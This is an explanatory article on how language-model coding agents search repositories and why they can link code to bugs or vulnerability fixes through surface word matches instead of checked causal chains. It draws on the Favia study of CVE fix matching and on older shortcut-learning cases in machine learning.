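# Superficial association versus causal grounding in language-model agents that work on code

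## How an agent searches code, and what a causal link in code is

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a body of source code. It calls tools such as file search, reads what they return, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Developers ask such agents causal questions, such as which change fixed a security vulnerability, which file holds a bug, or which service caused an outage. An agent can answer by tracing how a piece of code produces the effect, or by picking the code whose wording is most similar to the question. Causal grounding means basing the conclusion on a causal link that the agent has checked. Superficial association means concluding that two things are connected from surface cues alone. A surface cue is any feature of the text, such as a shared keyword, a file name, or a similar topic, that suggests relevance without establishing it. Both routes often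 lead to the same file, so telling them apart takes some care.

### Repositories, commits and tests

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes, which programmers add to one commit at a time. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a commit stores a snapshot of the whole project, a pointer to the previous snapshot, and a message in which the author can describe the purpose of the change. Git, the program that keeps this history for most projects, computes a diff, the line-by-line difference between two snapshots, on request. An agent can therefore read both the diff, which shows what changed, and the message, which is prose that its author may have written carefully or in a hurry.

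A bug report describes, in the writer's own words, something they saw the program do wrong. The writer often does not know which file is responsible. A test is a small program that runs part of the project on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for software work, defines the agent's task as a repository in a given state, a description of the problem in ordinary language, and some means of judging the result, typically a set of tests. At the start, the agent does not know which of perhaps thousands of files matter. Finding the right files, functions or lines is called localization.

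### The agent loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The model's information about a repository is therefore limited to the text its tool calls have added to the prompt and anything it retains from training.

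The record of such a run is a trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define it as a sequence of triples:

(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

Here t is a thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out; a is an action, such as a search or a test run; and r is the result. For example, the agent might write that it needs to see where a function `foo` is used, search for `foo`, and get back the matching lines. Bouzenia and Pradel collected 120 trajectories from three agents, all now old, and sorted the actions into eight kinds, including searching, reading files, writing a fix and running tests. RepairAgent and OpenHands took about 30 steps on average, and AutoCodeRover took six. The version of AutoCodeRover they studied did not run tests as part of its routine and stopped once it had changed the code, so it never observed what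 the change did.

### Two ways of searching

Lexical search looks for exact words or patterns. The usual tool is grep, a command that returns every line containing a given string. Ranking formulas such as BM25 also match words, but they order files by how well they match the query and give extra weight to words that are rare in the repository. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies largely on grep. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes it reading files, searching for strings and following references, with no index built in advance. This method is exact and always up to date, but it treats code as text. A search for `getUser` returns the line that defines the function, the lines that call it and any comment that mentions it. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) points out that text tools cannot tell these roles apart. A language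 server, the component behind "go to definition" in a code editor, can tell them apart because it keeps an index of what each name refers to. Anthropic warns that without one, Claude Code "pattern-matches on text and can land on the wrong symbol".

Embedding search compares texts by meaning, or something close to it. In the process described in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), a program cuts the repository into chunks, and a model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The same model turns the query into a vector, and the search returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. The query need not share any words with the code. In an example from *Semantic & agentic search*, part of the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a question about authentication leads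 to the file `middleware/session.ts`, in which the word "authentication" never appears. According to *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), an agent using embedding search can describe the behaviour it is looking for, while with grep it has to guess the repository's own terms and refine its guesses. An agent that has such an index may not use it. In *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone apparently replying for the company wrote that the agent relied mainly on grep and file reads at the time.

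For the present question, embedding search is no deeper than grep, because both rank code by resemblance. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues note that in a large repository, an embedding query can match many passages that are only superficially similar. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pandas, a Python library for data tables, where the right file for a change was `pandas/core/frame.py`. The developer's title for the change contained the words "DOC" and "docs". Given that title, the keyword method BM25 ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked the right file first. After a language model reworded the description in terms closer to the code, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh, although the code and the change were the same. Across the paper's benchmark, each method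 did better on some queries, and a fixed combination of the two did better than either alone.

### What makes a link causal

A causal link in code is a chain by which a piece of code produces an effect, so that changing the code would change the effect. The chain can run through three kinds of connection, usually mixed:

- **Data flow.** One statement sets a value and another reads it. If a program sets `x` to 10 and later computes `y` as `x + c`, then `y` depends on the first statement.
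- **Control flow.** A condition decides whether a statement runs at all. A line that runs only if `x` is greater than 2 depends on the line that tests `x`, even if it never uses the value.
- **Calls.** One function invokes another, often in a different file, passes values to it and gets a result back.

A programmer can trace such a chain by reading the code, but the chain shows only that one piece of code could affect another. The program may never take that path, or a later step may cancel the effect. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes how a defect leads to a failure. Many defects never cause a visible failure, because the defect must first run under conditions in which it corrupts part of the program's state, which Zeller calls an "infection", and the corrupted value must then survive until it produces something a user can see.

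For Zeller, a cause is an event without which the effect would not have occurred. A programmer can test for a cause by running the program again without it, whereas nobody can replay events this way in history or medicine. In this intervention test, the programmer changes the suspect code, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the effect changes. More formally, suppose that running code C on input and settings I produces the effect, and let C′ be identical to C except at the suspect place. The suspect code is a cause of the effect if running C′ on the same I does not produce it. The test needs both runs because observing the failing run alone cannot show what would happen if the code were different.

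Deleting the whole program also removes the failure, so Zeller restricts the test to the smallest difference that does so. Holding everything else fixed can be hard. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) gives the example of a function that fails to update a salary. Forcing it to report success leaves the salary unchanged, and other parts of the program may then break for a new reason. If two defects would each produce the failure on their own, repairing only one doesn't remove the failure, so the test misses both.

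Fariha and colleagues also show that correlation can mislead even when it is based on a program's behaviour rather than its wording. They studied a crash that occurred on only some runs of Npgsql, a library that connects applications to a database. A statistical method compared the failing runs with the successful ones and flagged 14 behaviours as strongly correlated with the crash, but only three were causally related to it. The others were symptoms or happened to occur at the same time. Their system separated the two groups by intervening, forcing a behaviour back to its value in a successful run and checking whether the crash still occurred.

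### A worked example

Take an invented case. A user reports that an exported report carries the wrong date and suspects the timezone. Reduce the bug report and two files to their main words:

| Text | Words |
|---|---|
| Bug report | export, report, date, wrong, timezone |
| `export_report.py` | export, report, date, format, write |
| `clock.py` | now, utc, offset, timezone |

The Jaccard index is a simple score for surface resemblance. It divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. The bug report and `export_report.py` share three of seven words, for a score of 0.43. The bug report and `clock.py` share one of eight, for a score of 0.125. `export_report.py` scores much higher, and its name matches as well.

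The user is in Tokyo, nine hours ahead of UTC (the world's reference time), and exports the report at 08:00 on 5 March. The export function gets the date by calling `now()` in `clock.py`, which reads the time in UTC, 23:00 on 4 March. `now()` should add nine hours, but a wrong sign makes it subtract them and return 14:00 on 4 March. `export_report.py` then formats this value correctly and writes "4 March" into the exported report. The wrong date appears in the output of `export_report.py` but comes from `clock.py`, so an agent that stopped at the line calling `now()` would miss the cause. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports similar failures, in which agents that search with grep stop at a function call and never reach the function itself.

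The intervention test here is to keep the input at 23:00 UTC and the setting at Tokyo, change the minus sign in `clock.py` to a plus, and export again. The date comes out as 5 March. Restoring `clock.py` and changing the date format in `export_report.py` instead still gives 4 March, in a different layout. The time has to stay fixed because the defect does not always produce a wrong date. It puts the clock 18 hours behind, so an export at 20:00 in Tokyo still gets the right date. An agent that changed an irrelevant line and tried again in the evening would wrongly conclude that it had found the cause.

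Adding 18 hours inside `export_report.py` would also correct the date. Zeller calls such a repair a workaround because the defect stays in the program. Every other function that calls `now()` would still get the wrong time. The intervention test can establish that a piece of code affects the failure, but to say that `clock.py` is at fault, one also has to know what `now()` should return.

### Finding a candidate and justifying a conclusion

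An agent can legitimately use keywords to find candidates. For example, it might search for "timezone", open `clock.py`, then follow the call from the export function and check the arithmetic. Whatever search tool the agent runs, its use of keywords is superficial association only when it treats a match as justification for a conclusion, such as naming `export_report.py` because the words match.

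A right answer also doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose the repository has 100 files, with "report" in 40 of them, "date" in 30, "export" in 10 and "timezone" only in `clock.py`. Suppose also that each shared word is weighted by the natural logarithm of 100 divided by the number of files that contain it, which is roughly how BM25 favours rare words. Then `export_report.py` scores 0.92 + 1.20 + 2.30 = 4.42, and `clock.py` scores 4.61. This slightly better keyword score now picks the right file, and an agent that reported the top result would be correct without looking at the sign, the offset or the call. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can reach a correct result by a poorly grounded route.

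Checks also differ in strength. Reading the chain from `export_report.py` to `clock.py` is a real check, though it falls short of proof by Zeller's standard. Running the changed code is a stronger check. To find which commit fixed a fault, an agent can run the same test on the snapshots before and after a commit, since the project's history already contains both. If the test fails before the commit and passes after it, the diff caused the change, regardless of the commit message.

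People who build and study these agents hold four views of superficial association, and one person can hold several of them. The first is that it is a failing of the models, which rely on resemblance when they cannot trace a cause. This view draws on a study of how agents look for security fixes. The second is that keyword search is a sound way to work on code. The third blames tests that reward keyword matching, and the fourth is that agents should have to show the causal link. People disagree about whether models go by the names in code or by what the code does when the two conflict, whether a correct answer shows that the agent traced the cause, and what can be learned from an agent's recorded steps.

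## The view that agents fall back on resemblance when they cannot trace a cause

The term "superficial association" comes from work on security fixes. In February 2026, André Storhaug, Jiamou Sun and Jingyue Li published Favia, an agent that judges whether a particular commit fixed a particular vulnerability. When they sorted its wrong verdicts by type of error, they labeled more than half "superficial association". They conclude that an agent that fails to establish a causal link tends to revert to shortcuts. Researchers have also diagnosed this problem in other kinds of machine-learning model. On this view, the models are at fault, because Favia had tools for reading the code and explicit instructions to check the cause.

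### The task and the agent

A publicly disclosed vulnerability has an entry in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), with a number and a short description of the flaw. *PatchHolmes* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same task, cites estimates that 60% to 63% of entries in the major databases have no link to the commit that fixed the flaw. It also explains that matching words is unreliable here because the entry tends to name the symptom, such as "buffer overflow", while the commit names the underlying bug, such as "out-of-bounds read".

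Favia first uses an older tool, PatchFinder, to rank the repository's commits by how closely their messages and diffs resemble the CVE description, using a word-matching score and a trained model. It keeps the top ten. An agent then examines each of the ten in a separate run, without seeing the other nine. The agent starts with the CVE number, the commit's diff and a copy of the repository from just before the commit. It can look up the CVE entry and the general class of weakness, search file names, search file contents for a string, and read a file 100 lines at a time. After at most 20 steps, it must give a yes or no, a confidence from 1 to 5, and an explanation.

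The instructions require the agent to work out the root cause of the vulnerability, interpret each change in the diff, and then check whether the new code would block the attack. The agent must not accept a commit merely because it touches the right file or function, since "superficial associations are not sufficient". However, none of the tools runs the project's code, so the agent could trace a causal chain by reading the code but could not carry out an intervention test.

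All this reading is expensive. Favia used about 67,200 tokens (word fragments, the unit providers charge by) per candidate, against 7,500 and 10,400 for two tools that use a language model without letting it explore the repository. Nearly all of those tokens were input, since the prompt grows with every step. Storhaug and colleagues estimated the cost at about $0.13 per candidate, or $1.30 per vulnerability, based on the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they used only for this estimate. They consider the extra tokens necessary to avoid false alarms, because the agent uses them to check each commit against the CVE entry and the code.

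### A fix and its look-alikes

The vulnerability CVE-2015-9251 shows how closely a wrong candidate can resemble the true fix. It was in jQuery, a library that many websites use to fetch data in the background. When jQuery requested data from another site and received JavaScript, it ran the script automatically, so the other site could execute code inside the user's page. The true fix adds a filter that blocks this automatic execution for requests to other sites. Another commit reorganises the code that handles those requests and uses much the same vocabulary, but has nothing to do with the vulnerability.

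When Yang and colleagues ran Favia on ten candidates for this vulnerability, it accepted all ten with the maximum confidence of 5. Because every candidate tied, the ranking kept their original order, which put the reorganisation first and the true fix ninth.

Storhaug and colleagues give an example in which the agent Favia did better than two single-pass tools, CommitShield and LLM4VFD. CVE-2014-9625 is a flaw in the function `GetUpdateFile`, in the VLC media player's `misc/update.c`. The function truncated a 64-bit number to 32 bits when reserving memory for a downloaded update, so a crafted file could overflow that memory. PatchFinder's sixth-ranked candidate was commit 705a427, which makes a function that encodes XML text check whether a memory stream opened successfully. Both single-pass tools classified it as a vulnerability fix. CommitShield relied on the commit message, which mentioned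 preventing "potential undefined behavior". LLM4VFD's output stated that the change did not address a buffer overflow but compared it to an old fix in Kodi, another media player. Favia rejected the commit because its file, function and type of flaw did not match the CVE.

This example is weaker evidence for causal reasoning than it looks. The explanations from CommitShield and LLM4VFD give reasons to think the commit fixes some vulnerability, but not that it fixes this one. And one can tell that `vlc_xml_encode` is not `GetUpdateFile` by comparing names, without tracing anything. The agent's trajectory, which Storhaug and colleagues read by hand, is better evidence. The agent had looked for `GetUpdateFile` in the repository as it stood before the commit and found the flaw already repaired. The commit therefore could not have fixed it, which is a causal reason for the rejection, though it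 does not appear in the agent's final explanation.

### Random candidates and similar ones

The central experiment tested the same agent with different wrong candidates. Storhaug and colleagues assembled about 8.3 million commits from 3,708 repositories and set some repositories aside for testing. In the random set, each vulnerability came with its true fixes and randomly chosen commits from the same repository, up to ten candidates in total. Many of the random commits are trivial to reject, such as one for a vulnerability in pytorch-lightning, a machine-learning library, that corrects a typo in the documentation. In the similar set, the candidates were PatchFinder's ten highest-ranked commits, so the wrong ones were hard negatives, meaning wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

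Precision is the share of accepted commits that are true fixes, and recall is the share of true fixes that the agent accepts. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are. Favia scored as follows with three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, all now far behind the best:

| Model | Candidates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
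| Gemma 3 27B | random | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | similar | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | random | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | similar | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | random | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-235B | similar | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

On similar candidates, Qwen3-235B, the strongest of the three models, accepts 98 of every 100 true fixes and misses 2. Its precision is 0.39, so it accepts about 251 commits in all, 153 of them wrongly. Nearly 99% of its errors are therefore acceptances of a look-alike. With random candidates, it wrongly accepts about 20 commits and misses 8 fixes for every 100 true fixes.

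Part of the fall in precision comes from the similar set having fewer true fixes, rather than from resemblance. PatchFinder left many of them out of its top ten. Storhaug and colleagues count 1,081 of the 1,857 true fixes in the similar set, or 58%, although elsewhere they put the ceiling at 48%. If we use the count of 1,081 and assume that both sets have ten candidates for each of the 1,252 vulnerabilities, Qwen3-235B accepted about 3.5% of the wrong candidates in the random set and about 14.5% in the similar set.

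That fourfold increase is the study's best evidence for the view, because the model, tools and instructions did not change. However, the agent still rejected about 85% of the look-alikes. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of keywords, because a commit worded like a fix often changes the same component and may repair a neighbouring flaw, which makes it harder to rule out even by careful reading.

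Storhaug and colleagues also argue that the agent's lead over simpler tools grows when the candidates are similar, which would suggest that tracing causes helps more when resemblance is misleading. Their F1 scores give little support for this. Between random and similar candidates, Favia's lead over LLM4VFD fell from 0.04 to 0.01 with Llama and from 0.11 to 0.07 with Gemma, and rose only from 0.10 to 0.11 with Qwen. With Llama on similar candidates, both had a precision of 0.30, so being able to explore the repository did not reduce the proportion of false alarms.

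Agents may help more on an easier question. In *From LLMs to Agents*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a commit was a security fix of any kind. An agent working in a loop had the lowest false positive rate of the methods they compared. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it wrongly flagged 14.4% of ordinary commits. The models didn't have to match a commit to a particular vulnerability, so they could answer correctly without connecting the change to a specific cause.

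### How the errors got their labels

To find out why the agent failed, Storhaug and colleagues collected the trajectories that ended in a wrong verdict and gave each one to another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also received the CVE description, and assigned each failure to one of eight categories:

| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Superficial association | The agent inferred a match from keywords, file names or similar concepts, without real evidence |
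| Failed to find relevant context | It did not find the relevant files |
| CVE misinterpretation | It misunderstood the root cause, the affected component or the way the attack works |
| Memorized CVE | It answered from memory without looking up the CVE entry |
| Incorrect classification | It gathered reasonable evidence but drew the wrong conclusion |
| Ran out of budget | It seemed to be on the right track when its steps ran out |
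| Gave up prematurely | It stopped after running into some difficulty |
| Other | Anything else |

Superficial association accounted for 58.7% of the errors on similar candidates and 55.9% on random ones. Misinterpretation of the CVE accounted for 29.8% and 22.9%. The other six categories together made up 11.5% and 21.2%, so agents seldom failed because they ran out of steps or could not find the files. (The study also checked separately for runs that skipped the CVE lookup.)

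These figures are about the strongest evidence currently available for the view. Superficial association was the most common label even though the agent had access to the code, plenty of steps and a warning against exactly this mistake. This is partly because of the CVE entries. The pytorch-lightning entry contains little more than the statement that the library is vulnerable to "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", which gives an agent almost no mechanism to trace. That hardly matters when the candidate is random, but when it is similar, the agent has to fill in the mechanism itself, and Storhaug and colleagues think it then turns to overlapping words.

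### What the labels can bear

The percentages are shares of errors and don't measure how often agents rely on resemblance overall. By the same rough count as before, the three models together got about 20% of their verdicts on similar candidates wrong, so the superficial-association label applies to about 12% of those verdicts.

The percentages also do not show that relying on resemblance causes errors, because nobody labelled the correct verdicts. If 59% of the correct acceptances also rested on matching words and file names, the habit would be equally common among right and wrong acceptances and would not explain which ones were wrong. Making that comparison would require giving the labelling model a mixture of right and wrong verdicts without telling it which were which.

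A more serious problem is that Storhaug and colleagues removed the tool outputs from the trajectories, so the labelling model had only the task, the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls. The tool calls showed, for example, that the agent had opened `misc/update.c`, but not what the file contained. Yet the difference between superficial association ("without real evidence") and incorrect classification (reasonable evidence, wrong conclusion) depends on what the agent found. An agent that read the right function and then wrote a short, careless explanation could easily receive the first label when it should have received the second.

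The wording of the task may also have biased the labels, though the results can't show whether it did. The task text that the labelling model read warns about "superficial associations", which is nearly the exact name of one of its eight options. In their discussion of threats to validity, Storhaug and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model may have introduced noise, but note that it comes from a different model family than the agents. They report no human check of the labels. They did read some runs by hand, including those in which the agent seemed to answer from memory, but that does not show how often a person would agree with the superficial-association label.

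The category also fits false alarms almost by definition, since it covers agents that "inferred a match". On similar candidates, about 99% of the three models' errors are false alarms. On random candidates, about 20% of their errors are misses, in which the agent failed to infer a real match. If the labelling model followed the definition and gave this label only to false alarms, superficial association makes up about 70% of the false alarms on random candidates and 60% on similar ones, a fall instead of the small rise that Storhaug and colleagues report.

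Even taken at face value, the rise is only 2.8 percentage points. The share of errors caused by misinterpreting the CVE rose by 6.9 points when the candidates became more alike. Better tracing would not fix those errors, because an agent that misreads the root cause may trace the code carefully and still choose the wrong commit. The number of errors of both kinds rose sharply because the agent made many more errors overall, but we would expect that under almost any explanation of why similar candidates are hard.

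The claim that agents *revert* to shortcuts goes further still, because it implies that the agent first tries to trace the cause, fails, and then settles for a match. Each run received a single label, which would be the same whether the agent tried to trace the cause and gave up or never tried. The claim is a reasonable interpretation of the trajectories, but the experiment did not test it. A direct test would use counterfactual reruns, for example with the shared keywords removed from a look-alike while its code still did the same thing. If the agent then rejected commits it had accepted before, the keywords had led it to accept them.

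### Other reasons to accept a look-alike

Favia's design may account for many of the false alarms. The agent judges each candidate alone, so it never has to choose between plausible commits and can accept all ten, as it did with jQuery. Yang and colleagues tested an alternative in which the agent sees a list of 100 candidates, reads a few and submits one. They ran both systems with Qwen3-235B on 809 vulnerabilities from another dataset. Their agent's first choice was right for 60.0% of the vulnerabilities, and Favia's for 34.6%. When Favia received ten candidates from the same ranking, it reached 39.8%.

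The comparison is somewhat unfair to Favia, which was built to give verdicts and could rank candidates only by sorting those verdicts by confidence. Still, the same model did much better when it could compare candidates. Replacing Qwen3-235B with a model that has about a seventh as many active parameters lowered the score by less than one point. If the main problem were that the model cannot trace causes, one would expect the choice of model to matter more and the presentation of the candidates less.

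Yang and colleagues then took tools away from their own agent to see which ones mattered:

| What the agent could see | Right first choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing (top-ranked candidate, no agent) | 32.6% |
| First line of each commit message, with counts of changed files by type | 48.2% |
| Full messages and lists of changed files as well | 57.5% |
| The diffs as well | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement came before the agent saw any changed code. Messages and file names are surface cues, and an agent that could compare them across candidates did better than Favia did with the diffs and the whole repository. So reliance on surface cues cannot fully explain Favia's errors. The cues may have been good enough for picking the best candidate from a list, but not for judging whether any one candidate was the fix.

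Some of the look-alikes may also be real fixes that the dataset does not record. Yang and colleagues point out that developers often copy a fix to older versions of a program or split it over several commits, and that vulnerability databases record only some of these commits. Unrecorded copies would probably rank high in PatchFinder's list, since their text is nearly identical to the recorded fix. If the agent accepts one, its correct verdict counts as a false alarm, and the labelling model has to find something wrong with it. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the Favia data.

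### What people found when they checked errors by hand

Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, had people examine the errors of models trained to classify commits as security fixes or not. Unlike agents, these models saw a fixed piece of text and could not look anything up. One of them, CodeBERT, reached an F1 of 0.88 with the commit message and the diff, 0.86 with the message alone and 0.64 with the diff alone. It had learned to classify commits mainly by their messages.

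The team then trained a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on diffs alone and reviewed 200 of its mistakes. Most of the false alarms that were the model's fault contained a pattern typical of security fixes, but in a place where an attacker could not exploit the flaw. Storhaug and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a change looks like a fix and the model does not establish that it prevents an attack. Many of the missed fixes had no recognisable security pattern in the diff, and the decisive evidence was elsewhere in the code. Adding related code to the input did not reliably help, which fits the view that models struggle to use causal evidence even when they have it.

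The same audit shows how much incorrect labels can distort such findings. Security experts checked 200 of the dataset's labels. They agreed with 91% of the security-fix labels on commits with a CVE entry, but with only 29% on commits without one, if the flaw had to be plausibly exploitable. In the broader of the team's two datasets, most of the fixes that the model seemed to miss were not security fixes, but an automatic analysis would have wrongly attributed each of these apparent errors to a reasoning failure.

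### Newer models

The models behind Favia were weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones have since done well on a mirror image of its task, finding the commit that introduced a bug when given the fix. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) tested agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on this task. On 100 Linux kernel fixes, all published after the model's training data ended, their agent reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier method.

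Given only the fix's diff, without its message, the agent still scored 0.73. With neither, it scored 0.48. So this agent, unlike CodeBERT, got most of its performance from the code change, although a diff also contains names and comments that an agent can match. In a simplified version of the system, the agent used resemblance to narrow the search. It took short text patterns from the fix, searched the candidates for them with grep, and then read and evaluated the matches before choosing.

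Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, repeated the task with Claude Sonnet 5 on 79 bugs in Java programs. They first edited each fix's message to remove clues to the commit that introduced the bug, such as its identifier or a description of the feature it had added. The agent scored an F1 of 0.771. The researchers found that some of its failures were real mistakes, but others came from wrong answers in the dataset or from cases where it was unclear which commit should count as introducing the bug. The score rose to 0.938 on a corrected dataset.

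An agent in these two studies has an advantage over Favia's agent, because a real fix shows where the bug was and what removed it, while a CVE entry may be a single vague sentence. High scores on the mirror task therefore don't show that a newer model would reject the jQuery reorganisation. Yang and colleagues reran Favia, but with the same Qwen model, and they counted its errors without categorising them. None of these experiments measured how often a current model would accept a look-alike in Favia's setting, or how often it would do so from surface cues alone.

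## How the failure compares with shortcut learning elsewhere in machine learning

Storhaug and colleagues wrote that their agent reverts to "shortcuts", a word with a technical meaning in machine learning. A shortcut is a rule that a model learns because it gives right answers during training, although it has little to do with the task. If superficial association in agents is the same thing, it comes from training, and researchers already know something about how to detect and reduce it. The older cases involve classifiers, which take one input and return a label. Agents differ from classifiers in several relevant ways, most importantly that they can look for more evidence.

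### Why training produces shortcuts

Developers train a model by showing it examples with known answers and adjusting it to make fewer errors. This favours any feature of the input that predicts the answer, even if the feature has no bearing on what the answer should be. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes many known failures as cases of shortcut learning, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

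"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Sorting by position, by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have fit the training pictures, and nothing in them indicated which rule a person would have wanted.

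An ordinary test set can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because researchers usually make it by setting aside some of the data they collected for training. Only data that differs in some systematic way can separate the two. Geirhos and colleagues explain that networks tend to settle on the shortcut because the usual training objective does little to push a network beyond a simple predictor that works, and the usual optimisation method favours simple functions. Collecting more data seldom helps. For example, cows mostly stand on grass in large photo collections too, so a network can still identify them by the grass.

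### Three older cases

In natural-language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, and a model could handle those by adding a crude rule about the word "not". That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000 training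 examples, from which the model could learn that word order matters.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break the rule or a narrower version of it. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. It scored at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer, but between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of pair, where they give the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%).

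BERT could tell subjects from objects, since it did well on grammar tests that require this, so McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame on the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the original training set, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS and did no worse on MNLI. The improvement didn't always extend to new kinds of sentence. In one run, the added pairs included passive sentences only where the answer was no. BERT then got every passive example wrong where the answer was yes, perhaps because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive first sentence implies nothing.

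Later work suggests that HANS is a less simple case than it first appeared. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar scores on the ordinary test and found that they ranged from 5% to 55% on misleading word-overlap pairs, so the training data alone evidently doesn't determine which rule a model learns. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), models scored 56.2% on misleading HANS pairs but 93.6% on comparable pairs from MNLI itself, so some of the failure on HANS may come from its unusual sentences. Larger models improved unevenly. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4, now long out of date, scored above 90% on the misleading word-overlap pairs but below 50% on two narrower patterns, such as inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

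A cue can also predict the answer in the data without the model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) checked this by removing cues from sentences while keeping the right answer the same, then measuring whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they examined, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six.

In a study of chest X-rays, the cue was the hospital system an image came from, which had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive image higher than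 a random negative one. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from both combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. The combined score is higher because knowing the hospital helps when the images are mixed. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them, gives an AUC of 0.861.

A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two, partly because of metal markers that technicians place in the frame. That shows only that the information was available. To find out whether a pneumonia detector would use it, Zech and colleagues built training sets with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals:

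| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the network did much better on images from those hospitals and no better elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the difference is large. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes the same problem in COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, models still used differences between data sources after researchers cropped the images to the lungs to remove the obvious cues.

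The case nearest to Favia concerns vulnerability detectors, which read one function and judge whether it contains a security flaw. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six of them, all small language models by current standards. Their mean accuracy was 65.7% on the usual test set, but it fell to 43.4% on vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. A detector that gave both versions the same verdict would have scored 50%, so on average these detectors got more pairs backwards than right. They were responding mostly to something other than the flaw. Renaming a function or its parameters lowered accuracy by about one point or less, so they weren't relying mostly on names either. Adding a harmless extra function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector.

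*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) later showed that a simple classifier could score well using only the number of times each word occurred in a function. It reached 63% accuracy on one popular dataset, compared with 68% for the best detector, and an F1 of 0.86 on another, compared with 0.96. On a third dataset it failed, with an F1 of 0.11 compared with 0.48.

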